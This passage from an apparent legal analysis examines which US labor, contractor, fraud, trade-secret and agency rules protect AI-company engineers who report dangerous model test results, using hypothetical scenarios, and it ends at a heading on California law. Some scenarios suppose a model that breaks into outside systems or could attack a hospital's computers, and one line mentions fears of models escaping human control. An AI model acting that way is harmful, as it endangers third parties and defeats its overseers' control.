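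In a March 2023 memorandum, Jennifer Abruzzo, then the general counsel, wrote that the decision also applied to agreements made before the ruling, and that similar terms in other employment documents could be unlawful. She thought a company could still protect trade secrets with a narrow confidentiality clause and forbid maliciously untrue statements. Her memorandum was only guidance, so William Cowen, the acting general counsel who followed her, was able to rescind it in February 2025. Carey has endorsed his rescissions of earlier guidance, according to Proskauer's *No Harm, No Foul*. The 2023 decision itself remained in force.

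OpenAI's exit papers went further than the hospital's because they put vested equity at risk, and OpenAI was still using them in early 2024, a year after the ruling. They were very probably unlawful for staff who were not supervisors or managers. If the Board makes a company withdraw such a clause, a worker can benefit even when what she wants to say has little to do with working conditions, because the clause no longer restricts any of her speech. But the company could replace it with a narrower one.

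Her NDA is harder to challenge. The Board judges rules for current employees by the test in *Stericycle* (2023) (described in Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*). A rule is presumptively unlawful if it reasonably tends to discourage employees from using their rights. The employer can rebut this by showing that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule would not serve. A ban on disclosing a model's test results could well pass this test, particularly if the company exempts information about pay and working conditions.

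The National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the Board dismissed a challenge to an employer's limits on forwarding work documents to personal accounts and sharing company information with outsiders. The Board treated the limits as rules about the use of company technology, which it judges by a test more lenient to employers than *Stericycle*. The rules exempted information about employees' wages, benefits and working conditions. An AI company could adopt the same rules and exemption, and an engineer would still have no right to send her results to anyone outside the company.

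### The Board's position in late 2026

*McLaren Macomb* was still binding in November 2026, but the Board now has the votes to overrule it. The Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed member Gwynne Wilcox. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). By tradition, the Board overrules a precedent only with three votes. Republicans have had three since James Macy joined in August, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery*.

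Carey has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* and *Stericycle* in pending cases. Dinsmore's *NLRB's General Counsel Highlights Current and Anticipated Precedential Challenges* reports that she wants it to find severance agreements unlawful only on the basis of their explicit terms. A company might then be able to use a broad non-disparagement clause that did not mention labor rights. In a September ruling, the new majority restored an employer-friendly standard on misconduct during protected activity. The National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) predicts that this will be the first of several such rulings. The Supreme Court has since left Wilcox's removal in place, so a future president could reverse these changes just as quickly.

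Carey's choice of cases may affect workers sooner than any new ruling. A worker cannot sue under Section 7. She must file a charge within six months, and no court can review the general counsel's decision not to prosecute it. Carey's *Case Handling Guidance* (2026) set priorities for the Board's regional offices in February. According to CDF Labor Law's *NLRB Shifts Focus to Efficient Case Handling*, the offices are to spend little effort on possibly unlawful policies that nobody has enforced and that have had no actual effect on employees. Proskauer adds that the offices may dismiss charges over such policies if the parties do not settle.

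The SEC took the opposite approach when it penalized KBR for the wording of a confidentiality statement, even though it knew of no one the statement had deterred. Carey's priorities make a similar case against an AI company unlikely, because a worker who stays silent under an NDA usually leaves no evidence that it deterred her. But Carey has told regional offices to keep applying current Board law, including *McLaren Macomb*, so a worker whose employer has threatened her over a severance agreement still has a case worth bringing.

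### Section 11(c) and hazards at work

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids anyone to dismiss or otherwise discriminate against an employee for making a complaint "under or related to" that Act. Unlike Section 7, it protects supervisors and employees who act alone. The Department of Labor's regulations also protect employees who complain in good faith only to their employer.

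The procedure is much less generous than the one under Sarbanes-Oxley. The worker has 30 days from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department, rather than 180. If the department's investigators find a violation, the Secretary of Labor can sue the employer in federal court. If the Secretary does not sue, courts have held that the worker cannot sue on her own. The worker also has to show that she would have kept her job if she had not reported the safety concern, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley she only has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision.

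Most warnings about AI would fall outside section 11(c), so none of this would matter for them. The Act requires employers to protect their own employees from hazards at work, and the department's regulations exclude "complaints touching only upon general public safety and health". Section 11(c) covers an engineer who reports that a robot in the company's laboratory might strike a technician, even if the fault lies in an AI model that controls the robot. It probably doesn't cover her if she reports that the same model could attack a hospital's computers. Arguing that a large enough catastrophe would also kill the company's staff doesn't help, because they would face that danger as members of the public rather than because of where they work.

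### The engineer under both laws

In version A, the company has broken no law and the engineer tells a federal agency about the model. She acted alone in going to her manager and then the agency, much as Prill did with his truck. Her concern is for people outside the company, like that of the nurses who called the hotline. Either fact would probably be enough for the Board to reject her case. Section 11(c) protects employees who act alone, but it does not cover the subject of her report. If the company fired her on 1 March, she would have until 31 March to complain to the Department of Labor and until 1 September to file a charge with the Board, and she would probably lose both cases.

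She could strengthen her position before going to the agency. If she and two colleagues told their manager together that the company was making them run dangerous tests without proper equipment and would hold them responsible for an accident, they would have a fair claim under Section 7. But she would need to know this in advance, and the complaint would have to be true. Section 7 would protect that complaint more securely than anything she later told the agency about the model.

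In version D she goes to a journalist. Workers can appeal to the public under Section 7, and a federal court in Kansas held in 1982 that section 11(c) protected a worker who had spoken to a newspaper about workplace hazards. But if she tells the journalist what the model can do, she is an expert criticizing her employer's product for the public's benefit, as the technicians in Charlotte were. She would also reveal test results that her NDA covers, which gives the company a separate reason to dismiss her. She would have a better chance if she and her colleagues spoke to the journalist about the NDA and left out the test results.

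## Which other federal laws and agencies already cover AI workers?

Two federal statutes protect private employees who warn of a danger to the public, but only if their employer holds a federal contract or grant. The protection applies even if nobody has broken a law and the danger is unrelated to the employee's own workplace. Other federal laws protect workers who report fraud against the government or give information to law enforcement, and one shields them from trade-secret lawsuits.

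### Employees of federal contractors

Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* bars federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against employees for reporting certain problems. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of gross mismanagement or abuse of authority in a federal contract or grant, a gross waste of federal money, a breach of the legal rules for such contracts and grants, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A parallel statute, *10 USC 4701* (2023), covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

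Every item on the list except danger to the public must relate to federal contracts, grants or money. An engineer at a federal contractor could therefore argue that the law protects her if she reports a danger in any of the company's products. When Congress wanted a narrower rule in the 2009 economic stimulus law, it protected only reports of dangers related to the use of stimulus funds.

Companies could argue that the danger must be related to a federal contract or grant. When Representative Eric Burlison presented a bill to the House in July 2026 that keeps the current wording, he described the danger as one "related to a contract or grant" (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill's sponsors used nearly the same words in a press release. A court that starts from the text should side with the engineer, but she would be safer if the government were buying the model she was warning about.

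The danger must also be substantial and specific. Federal employees have long had protection under the same phrase, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer who has watched a model break into outside systems has much more evidence on these three points than a colleague who fears that some future model might escape human control.

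The employee also has to choose the right recipient. The statutes protect reports to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the independent watchdog inside a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office
- a federal employee responsible for overseeing the contract
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
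- a court or grand jury
- someone at the company who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

A report to the company's compliance office therefore counts, but a report to the engineer's own manager counts only if the manager's job includes dealing with misconduct. A report to a journalist does not count.

### The inspector general and the route to court

An employee who has suffered retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency involved. The inspector general must investigate and report within 180 days unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a violation or repeats an earlier case. The employee can agree to extend that deadline by up to 180 days. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and other compensation, and to pay her legal costs.

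If the agency rejects an engineer's complaint, or has made no order 210 days after she filed it, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. If she filed on 1 March 2027, she could normally sue from late September and would then have two years to do so. The burdens of proof are like those under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can meet hers by showing that the person who fired her knew of her report and acted soon afterwards.

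Workers sometimes win these cases. In October 2026 a defense contractor's former employee won $1.2 million after a Colorado jury found that the company had violated the defense statute and wrongfully discharged them, Dupont reported in *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says* (2026).

An NDA cannot waive these rights, because both statutes bar any agreement, policy or condition of employment from doing so. Most federal contracts also contain a clause forbidding the contractor to use confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, according to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). The clause, which resembles the SEC's Rule 21F-17, does not mention dangers to the public.

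### AI companies that sell to the government

Several leading AI developers do business with the government. In June 2025 the Defense Department made an agreement worth up to $200 million with a subsidiary of OpenAI, and a month later it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Employees at these companies may have a protection that workers at a developer with no government business lack, even if both groups test equally dangerous models.

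The form of a deal could still leave employees without the law's protection. The Defense Department's award to OpenAI was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement for developing prototypes that is legally distinct from an ordinary procurement contract. The defense statute refers to contracts and grants, so OpenAI could argue that this award did not trigger it. The company could also argue that the contractor is its subsidiary, which may not be the engineer's employer. She probably cannot see the paperwork that would settle either question. Even if this award does not cover her, a contract with another agency might.

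Both statutes largely exclude work for intelligence agencies. They don't protect a contractor's employee who reports on an intelligence agency's activities or reports information she discovered while providing services to one. Section 4712 also creates no new right to disclose classified information. An engineer who finds a flaw while adapting a model for an intelligence agency may therefore have less protection than a colleague who finds the same flaw in the commercial version.

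An executive order that President Trump signed on 20 November 2026 may make contractors warier of employees who talk to Congress. It requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency of congressional requests about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold information that the White House or the agency considers privileged. It does not change the whistleblower statutes, but those statutes allow a reprisal if an official with the necessary authority has issued a mandatory order for it. The National Law Review reports that no court has decided whether an instruction under the executive order could count as such an order.

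### The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act

Congress is considering a bill that would remove this exception. On 29 April 2026 the Senate passed S. 874, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2026). On 21 May it passed a second version, S. 4631, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The House passed its own bill, H.R. 5578, on 20 July. S. 4631 differs from the House bill mainly in that it would extend protection to contractors of intelligence agencies, as FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains.

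None of these bills had become law by 1 December. The House debated S. 4631 on 30 November but postponed the vote after a member objected that too few colleagues were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill Held* (2026). The House schedule listed the bill "as amended", according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), so if the House passes it, the Senate would still have to approve the changes. All three bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

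S. 4631 and the House bill would make several changes that matter to AI workers:

- Employees could refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to a contract.
- Employers could no longer use an arbitration clause to keep a claim out of court. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that the present wording of section 4712 allows this.
- Officials would have no authority to ask a contractor for a reprisal, and an agency could propose discipline for those who did.
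- Former employees would have explicit protection for reports they made before leaving.

The last change would not help someone who reports a danger only after resigning. Both versions would also keep danger to the public as a separate item with no mention of a contract, which would help an engineer argue that she can report any dangerous product.

### Fraud against the government

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits false claims for federal money. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The Act also forbids retaliation against people who try to stop such fraud. A dismissed worker has three years to sue and doesn't have to go to an agency first. She can win her job back, double back pay and her legal costs.

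Unlike Dodd-Frank, the False Claims Act protects employees who have reported only to a supervisor, and it applies to private companies. *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (The Employment Law Group, 2026), written by a firm that represents whistleblowers, says the Act also protects employees who refuse to take part in the fraud. In one of the firm's cases, a jury awarded more than $819,000 to a University of Virginia employee, who did not have to show that he had planned to sue under the Act or even knew of it.

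A false safety claim could fall under the False Claims Act if a company made it to get paid. Suppose a developer assures a federal agency that its model cannot attack outside systems, although its tests have shown that it can, and the agency buys the model. An engineer punished for objecting would have a plausible retaliation claim. Proving the fraud itself would also require showing that the assurance was material to the agency's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). That would be hard to show if the agency knew of the test results and paid anyway.

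The Act is of little use if the company misled only investors or the public, because the lie did not lead the government to pay anything. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) offers exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI as a possible example of fraud under the Act, but the two cases it cites are SEC settlements with investment advisers over misleading investors, not billing the government.

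### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. It protects contractors and consultants as well as employees.

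The engineer can therefore show her test results to a lawyer if she suspects a violation and her only purpose is to decide whether to report it. Employers must give notice of this immunity in contracts about confidential information, so her NDA may mention it. If an employer has not given an employee this notice, it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal Act.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had removed documents from an insurance company and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer's lawsuit because it did not yet have the facts needed to establish his immunity. A worker may therefore have to pay to defend a lawsuit even if the immunity eventually defeats it. The immunity provision also does not mention being fired or claims for breach of contract, so a company might sue under the NDA instead.

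Congress also limited the immunity to disclosures about suspected violations of law. An engineer who believes a release is dangerous but legal has no immunity under this provision, even if she tells the right official in confidence.

### Retaliation as a federal crime

OpenAI's whistleblowers cited 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about any federal offense, including securities fraud and computer crime. A law enforcement officer here is someone with authority to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The prosecutor must prove that the employer acted knowingly and intended to retaliate. Because the information must be truthful, a worker who makes an honest mistake may not be protected, whereas the contractor statutes require only a reasonable belief.

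A dismissed worker cannot sue under section 1513(e) directly, but she may be able to use it in a racketeering lawsuit. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court allowed such a suit by a man whose employer had fired him after he reported suspected tax fraud. He had to connect his dismissal to a wider pattern of crimes, which would be difficult in an ordinary dispute about a model's safety.

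### Agencies that can only listen

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and anyone can send it a tip. A company's claim is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC has long applied this rule to companies that broke their published privacy promises, and it could treat a false promise about safety tests the same way. Even without a false statement, the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

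In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could compare the two sets of documents to check what the companies promised against what they knew. An employee could tell the FTC which records to ask for.

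The FTC Act does not ban retaliation against employees who help the FTC. A 2021 House bill would have added a ban, but Congress did not pass it. A separate law protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations such as price-fixing, but it would not cover a report about false safety promises. Even if the FTC used an engineer's information to win a case against her company, it would have no power to get her job back.

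The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has staff better able to judge the information. It tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot make a company withdraw a model, and no statute forbids companies from dismissing people simply for contacting it. The contractor statutes do list the department's inspector general as a recipient of reports, so an employee of a contractor might gain protection by sending the same report there instead.

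| Office that receives the report | What it can do about the model or the company | Protection if the company fires the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of an agency that buys from the company | Investigate the contract | Contractor statutes |
| FBI or federal prosecutors | Investigate a crime | Contractor statutes if the company is a contractor; otherwise mainly section 1513(e) |
| Federal Trade Commission | Investigate deceptive or unfair practices | None under the FTC Act |
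| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test the model and give advice | None |

A contractor's employee could argue that the FTC is also a "law enforcement agency" under the contractor statutes. Because the FTC brings civil cases, not criminal ones, her argument would depend on a court reading that term broadly.

### The engineer's choice of office

In version A, the company has broken no law. The contractor statutes still give the engineer a good claim if the company has a federal contract and she reports the danger to the inspector general of the agency that buys from it, even if she has no safety role and acts alone. Bullock and Arnold doubted that existing law would help an employee who reported such test results, and outside contracting they are probably right. If the company has no federal contract, or if she tells only the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, none of these laws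 is likely to protect her job. She would also lack trade-secret immunity unless she suspected a violation, for example that the release was an unfair practice under the FTC Act.

In version B, where the company has misled investors, she is immune from trade-secret liability if she reports this confidentially to the authorities. If the deception was a federal crime and she truthfully reports it to the FBI, section 1513(e) makes it a crime to retaliate against her. The False Claims Act helps her only if the company repeated the false statement to get federal money. If it repeated the statement to customers, the FTC could also act on her report.

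In version C, the company has breached its published safety framework. The FTC could treat the breach as a broken promise to consumers, and the trade-secret immunity covers suspected violations of state as well as federal law. Neither would stop the company from firing her. The contractor statutes might, if the breach created a specific danger or if a federal contract required the company to follow the framework. If the company has no federal contract, she would have to look to California law.

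## How far can an agency go without a new statute?

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, but it has some choice in how to use them. It can open a tip line within days and close it just as quickly. A binding rule takes longer to make and undo, and needs much clearer authority. The table ranks five tools from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | Authority the agency needs | Time it takes | Who can undo it |
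|---|---|---|---|
| Tip line | A general power to investigate | Days or weeks | The agency, at any time |
| Guidance | A statute to interpret | Weeks or months, usually without public comment | The agency, at any time |
| Enforcement against a contract | A statute or rule that the contract breaks | Often more than a year for each case | A court; the agency can also stop bringing cases |
| Binding rule | Power from Congress to make rules on the subject | Several months at best, often years | A court, Congress, or the agency through a new rule |
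| Condition in government contracts | Power to buy, and a link between the condition and the purchase | Weeks for one contract, up to years for all contractors | The president, the agency, a court or Congress |

### Tip lines and rewards

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's online portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). She didn't need a new law to do this. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists powers she already had, including a state law on data security. In November she announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and began hiring lawyers for it (Legal 500, *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*,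 2026).

Anonymity protects a worker only while her company can't guess who she is. If an engineer has already told her manager about a flaw, the manager will probably suspect her when an investigator asks about it. The portal doesn't protect her then, so any protection has to come from another law. James can invite reports about unsafe practices but has no power to stop the ones that are legal.

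Federal agencies have even offered rewards without a new statute. The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a three-year pilot program in August 2024 that can pay a whistleblower up to 30% of the first $100 million the government recovers through forfeiture. Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* notes that the payments are fully discretionary, with no guaranteed minimum. The department's Antitrust Division could not pay rewards itself, so in July 2025 it partnered with the Postal Service, which could. Mondaq's *An Unusual Partnership* explains that each tip must therefore concern a violation that affects the Postal Service, its revenue or its property. Neither program would reward an engineer for reporting a dangerous model if no one had broken the law.

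An agency also needs staff who can judge the tips. The federal center that tests AI models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Guidance and enforcement against contracts

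An agency can change contracts with little effort by issuing guidance, because cautious companies often follow its reading of the law rather than risk a lawsuit. In 2023 the FTC's Bureau of Competition wrote that an NDA is void to the extent that it stops someone from speaking freely with the FTC. The bureau relied on the principle that a contract contrary to public policy is unenforceable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders and other consumer finance companies, cited this view when it took a similar position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-04* (2024). The FTC's view might help an engineer if her company sued her for talking to the agency, but it would not help her if the company fired her.

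An agency can also enforce its rules through penalties and orders, but it may take years to start. In 2017 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and other derivatives, adopted a rule like the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It brought its first case under the rule in June 2024, against a commodities trader that paid $55 million, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers. The settlement also covered other issues, so the amount is a poor guide to the penalty for a restrictive NDA alone.

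### Binding rules and contract conditions

To make a binding rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision. The SEC proposed Rule 21F-17 in November 2010 and published the final version in June 2011, which is quick for a federal rule. An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to repeat the process. Congress can cancel a recent rule faster under the Congressional Review Act, with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. The agency then can't issue substantially the same rule unless a new law allows it.

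An agency can sometimes stop applying a rule without repeating the process used to issue it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the press release was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. GAO cannot make the department apply the old rule.

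When the government is the buyer, it can ask for terms that it has no power to impose as a regulator. An agency could require an AI developer to let staff report dangerous test results to the agency, and to promise not to punish them for it. This could protect warnings that no statute covers. But an agency can impose such a contract term only on companies that want its business, and a president who wants the term in every contract has to show that it is closely connected to economical and efficient purchasing.

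In 2014, President Obama tried to change contractors' employment terms in this way. He ordered companies with federal contracts worth more than $1 million to stop forcing employees to arbitrate certain discrimination and sexual assault claims. The government took two years to write the rules. A federal judge in Texas blocked most of them in October 2016, and Congress canceled them the following March. By contrast, President Johnson's 1965 order against discrimination by contractors lasted almost 60 years before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

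### Legal limits on every agency

Only Congress can give a worker the right to sue under a federal regulation. A Justice Department regulation barred recipients of federal money from practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Martha Sandoval relied on it to sue Alabama for giving its driving test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that she couldn't, because Congress had provided a right to sue only over intentional discrimination. The Court wrote that a regulation "may not create a right that Congress has not". If an agency banned retaliation at AI companies by rule, a dismissed engineer might therefore have to wait for the agency to enforce the ban.

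Workers might not be able to sue to enforce a ban on retaliation even if it were written into a government contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court held that clinics could not sue drug companies for charging them more than the companies' pricing agreements with the government allowed. The agreements repeated duties from a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue. A contract that created new duties toward workers would be easier to distinguish from that case if it expressly allowed them to sue.

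Courts also no longer have to accept a reasonable reading of an unclear statute from the agency in charge of it. *Chevron* (1984) required that deference, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court must now find the best reading itself, although the agency's reasoning may persuade it. The decision matters more for formal rules than for guidance, because courts had usually given formal rules the most deference. Guidance did not bind companies even before 2024, although the lawyer Manny Newburger says in American Banker's *Trump's CFPB rescinds 70 guidance and enforcement documents* that the end of *Chevron* left none of the CFPB's guidance binding.

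An agency can also decide not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such decisions, though it left room for exceptions, such as a statute that tells the agency when to act. The CFPB faced few obstacles to dropping cases after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Of the 34 enforcement actions it had pending then, 20 ended in dismissal, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*.

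*Heckler* makes the effect of *Sandoval* much worse for workers. If only the agency can enforce a rule against retaliation, new agency leaders can choose not to enforce it, leaving workers without a remedy even though the rule is still in place.

Many workers have also agreed to arbitrate disputes privately instead of going to court. The National Labor Relations Board had decided that employers violated Section 7 by making employees arbitrate their claims one by one. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected that view 5–4, holding that the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce such agreements unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise in another statute. Congress did so in Sarbanes-Oxley, but an agency can't add the same exemption to a statute that lacks one.

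These arbitration agreements bind the worker but not the government. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could sue over the dismissal of an employee who had agreed to arbitrate, and could seek back pay and reinstatement for him. An agency can therefore go to court when the worker cannot, provided Congress has given it the power to bring the case.

### What Rule 21F-17 shows about delegated power

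Rule 21F-17 is the best evidence that an agency can still do a great deal. The Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC make rules "necessary or appropriate" to implement the Act's whistleblower section, which does not mention NDAs. The SEC reasoned that Congress had wanted to encourage reports and that impeding them would conflict with that purpose. It then wrote a broad rule, which has lasted through three changes of administration.

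*Loper Bright* does not necessarily threaten the rule. The Supreme Court recognized that Congress can give an agency flexibility by using words such as "appropriate". When it does, a court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, but does not replace the agency's policy with its own.

But another SEC rule from 2011 shows where this flexibility ends. Rule 21F-2 extended the right to sue under Dodd-Frank to some employees who had reported only inside their company. In *Digital Realty*, six years before it overruled *Chevron*, the Supreme Court refused to follow the rule because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The SEC could remove an obstacle to reports that Congress wanted to encourage, but it couldn't extend the right to sue to people Congress had left out. Nor could it extend Rule 21F-17 to reports about every dangerous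 AI model, because Congress gave it power only over reports of securities violations.

### The withdrawal of Circular 2024-04

The CFPB relied on a less specific statute when it addressed NDAs on 24 July 2024. Section 1057 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 forbids consumer finance companies and their service providers to fire or "discriminate against" employees who report suspected violations of consumer finance law. It covers employees whose tasks relate to a consumer financial product or service. An engineer who builds a lending chatbot for a bank might be covered, but the section would protect her only if she reported a suspected violation of consumer finance law.

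The CFPB reasoned in the circular that discrimination includes threats, and that an employee could reasonably take a broad NDA as a threat to sue or dismiss her for going to the authorities. The risk was greatest when a company demanded a signature during an internal investigation or after discovering wrongdoing. It didn't matter whether the company ever carried out the threat or whether a court would enforce the NDA.

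The CFPB warned that even an NDA that banned disclosure only "to the extent permitted by law" could be a problem, because an employee may not know what the law permits. A company could greatly reduce its risk by stating that employees were free to speak to government agencies. The CFPB cited the SEC's case against KBR as an example, but the SEC could rely on a rule against impeding reports, while the CFPB had to derive its ban on NDAs from the words "discriminate against".

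Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Tries to Stretch Section 1057 of the CFPA* (2024) states the industry's main objection in its title. The objection has some force, since Section 1057 bans discrimination against employees for reporting, and a company that gives every new employee the same NDA has not yet singled out anyone for doing so. The CFPB's reading is more convincing when a company demands an NDA only from witnesses to possible wrongdoing. Either way, an employee couldn't have sued under the circular, because it created no enforceable rights.

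The CFPB withdrew the circular less than ten months later, on 12 May 2025, when its acting director, Russell Vought, withdrew 67 guidance documents in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). He said that the CFPB would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody's interest in relying on generally non-binding documents was strong enough to justify keeping them. He did not say that the circular had misread section 1057. He described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while the CFPB reviewed its guidance.

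The CFPB did not invite public comments on the withdrawal or prepare a cost-benefit analysis, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). It sent the withdrawal to Congress as a rule only in October 2025, five months after treating it as effective. Sending it allowed Congress to review the withdrawal itself under the Congressional Review Act.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S.J. Res. 135 on 19 March 2026 to cancel the withdrawal of the circular, according to The Lobby News' *S.J.Res. 135* (2026). It was one of 19 resolutions about the CFPB's withdrawn guidance. On 12 May the White House opposed all 19 in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) and said the president's advisers would recommend a veto.

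The next day Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked the Senate to take up S.J. Res. 135. He argued that broad NDAs leave whistleblowers facing threats of lawsuits, and praised the Republican senator Chuck Grassley for his long support of whistleblowers. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2026) shows that the Senate rejected Welch's motion by voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. That afternoon the Senate rejected a motion on another of the 19 resolutions in a recorded vote of 52 to 48, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

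If the resolution had become law, the CFPB would have needed new legislation to withdraw the circular again in substantially the same way. But the circular still would not have bound companies, and the CFPB could have declined to bring cases based on it.

Section 1057 remains in force. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns companies that some of the withdrawn guidance restated duties the statutes already imposed. An employee can still complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation, and state attorneys general can enforce the Act. They can make the same argument about NDAs as the CFPB did, but a court need not accept it.

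### Could an agency protect version A by rule?

In version A, the company has broken no law and the engineer warns a federal agency about the model. No agency now has clear authority to protect her through a rule for all AI companies. The SEC's whistleblower powers cover securities violations, and the Department of Labor's safety powers cover hazards to employees. The National Labor Relations Board could try to treat warnings about a dangerous product as "mutual aid or protection" under Section 7. A court would then decide for itself whether that was the best reading of the 1935 law, and a later Board could abandon that reading.

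The FTC has already failed in a similar attempt to change employment contracts. In April 2024 it adopted a rule against nearly all noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining rival companies. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, because she found that Congress had not given the FTC power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. A rule against NDAs that conceal AI dangers would face the same objection. The FTC has a separate power to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, but to use it, the agency would have to show how the NDAs harm consumers and follow a much slower procedure.

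A condition in government contracts comes closest to protecting an engineer who raises safety concerns. The contractor statutes already protect reports made to certain officials about a substantial and specific danger. An agency could ask a developer to extend that protection to reports made to the federal center that tests models. This would not help engineers at companies without federal contracts, and the next administration could leave the condition out of new contracts.

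To cover every developer, an agency would need Congress to give it rulemaking authority like that in Dodd-Frank's whistleblower section, but for reports of a substantial and specific danger from AI. The agency could then decide by rule how workers should submit reports and which contract terms unlawfully impede reporting. Congress would have to put the right to sue and any exemption from arbitration in the statute itself.

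Congress could also give an agency the power to order a company to hold back a dangerous model. In 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model further. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block deployment, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. If an agency had that authority, an engineer who reported that her company had disobeyed an order would be reporting a violation of law. She would still need a statute that forbade the company to fire her for it.

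## What do California's whistleblower statutes protect?

California law may protect an engineer even if their company has no federal contract. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report suspected violations of law. SB 53 applies only to companies that train the largest AI models, and it protects some of their employees who report dangers, even if no law has been broken.

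### Section 1102.5 and reports of illegal conduct

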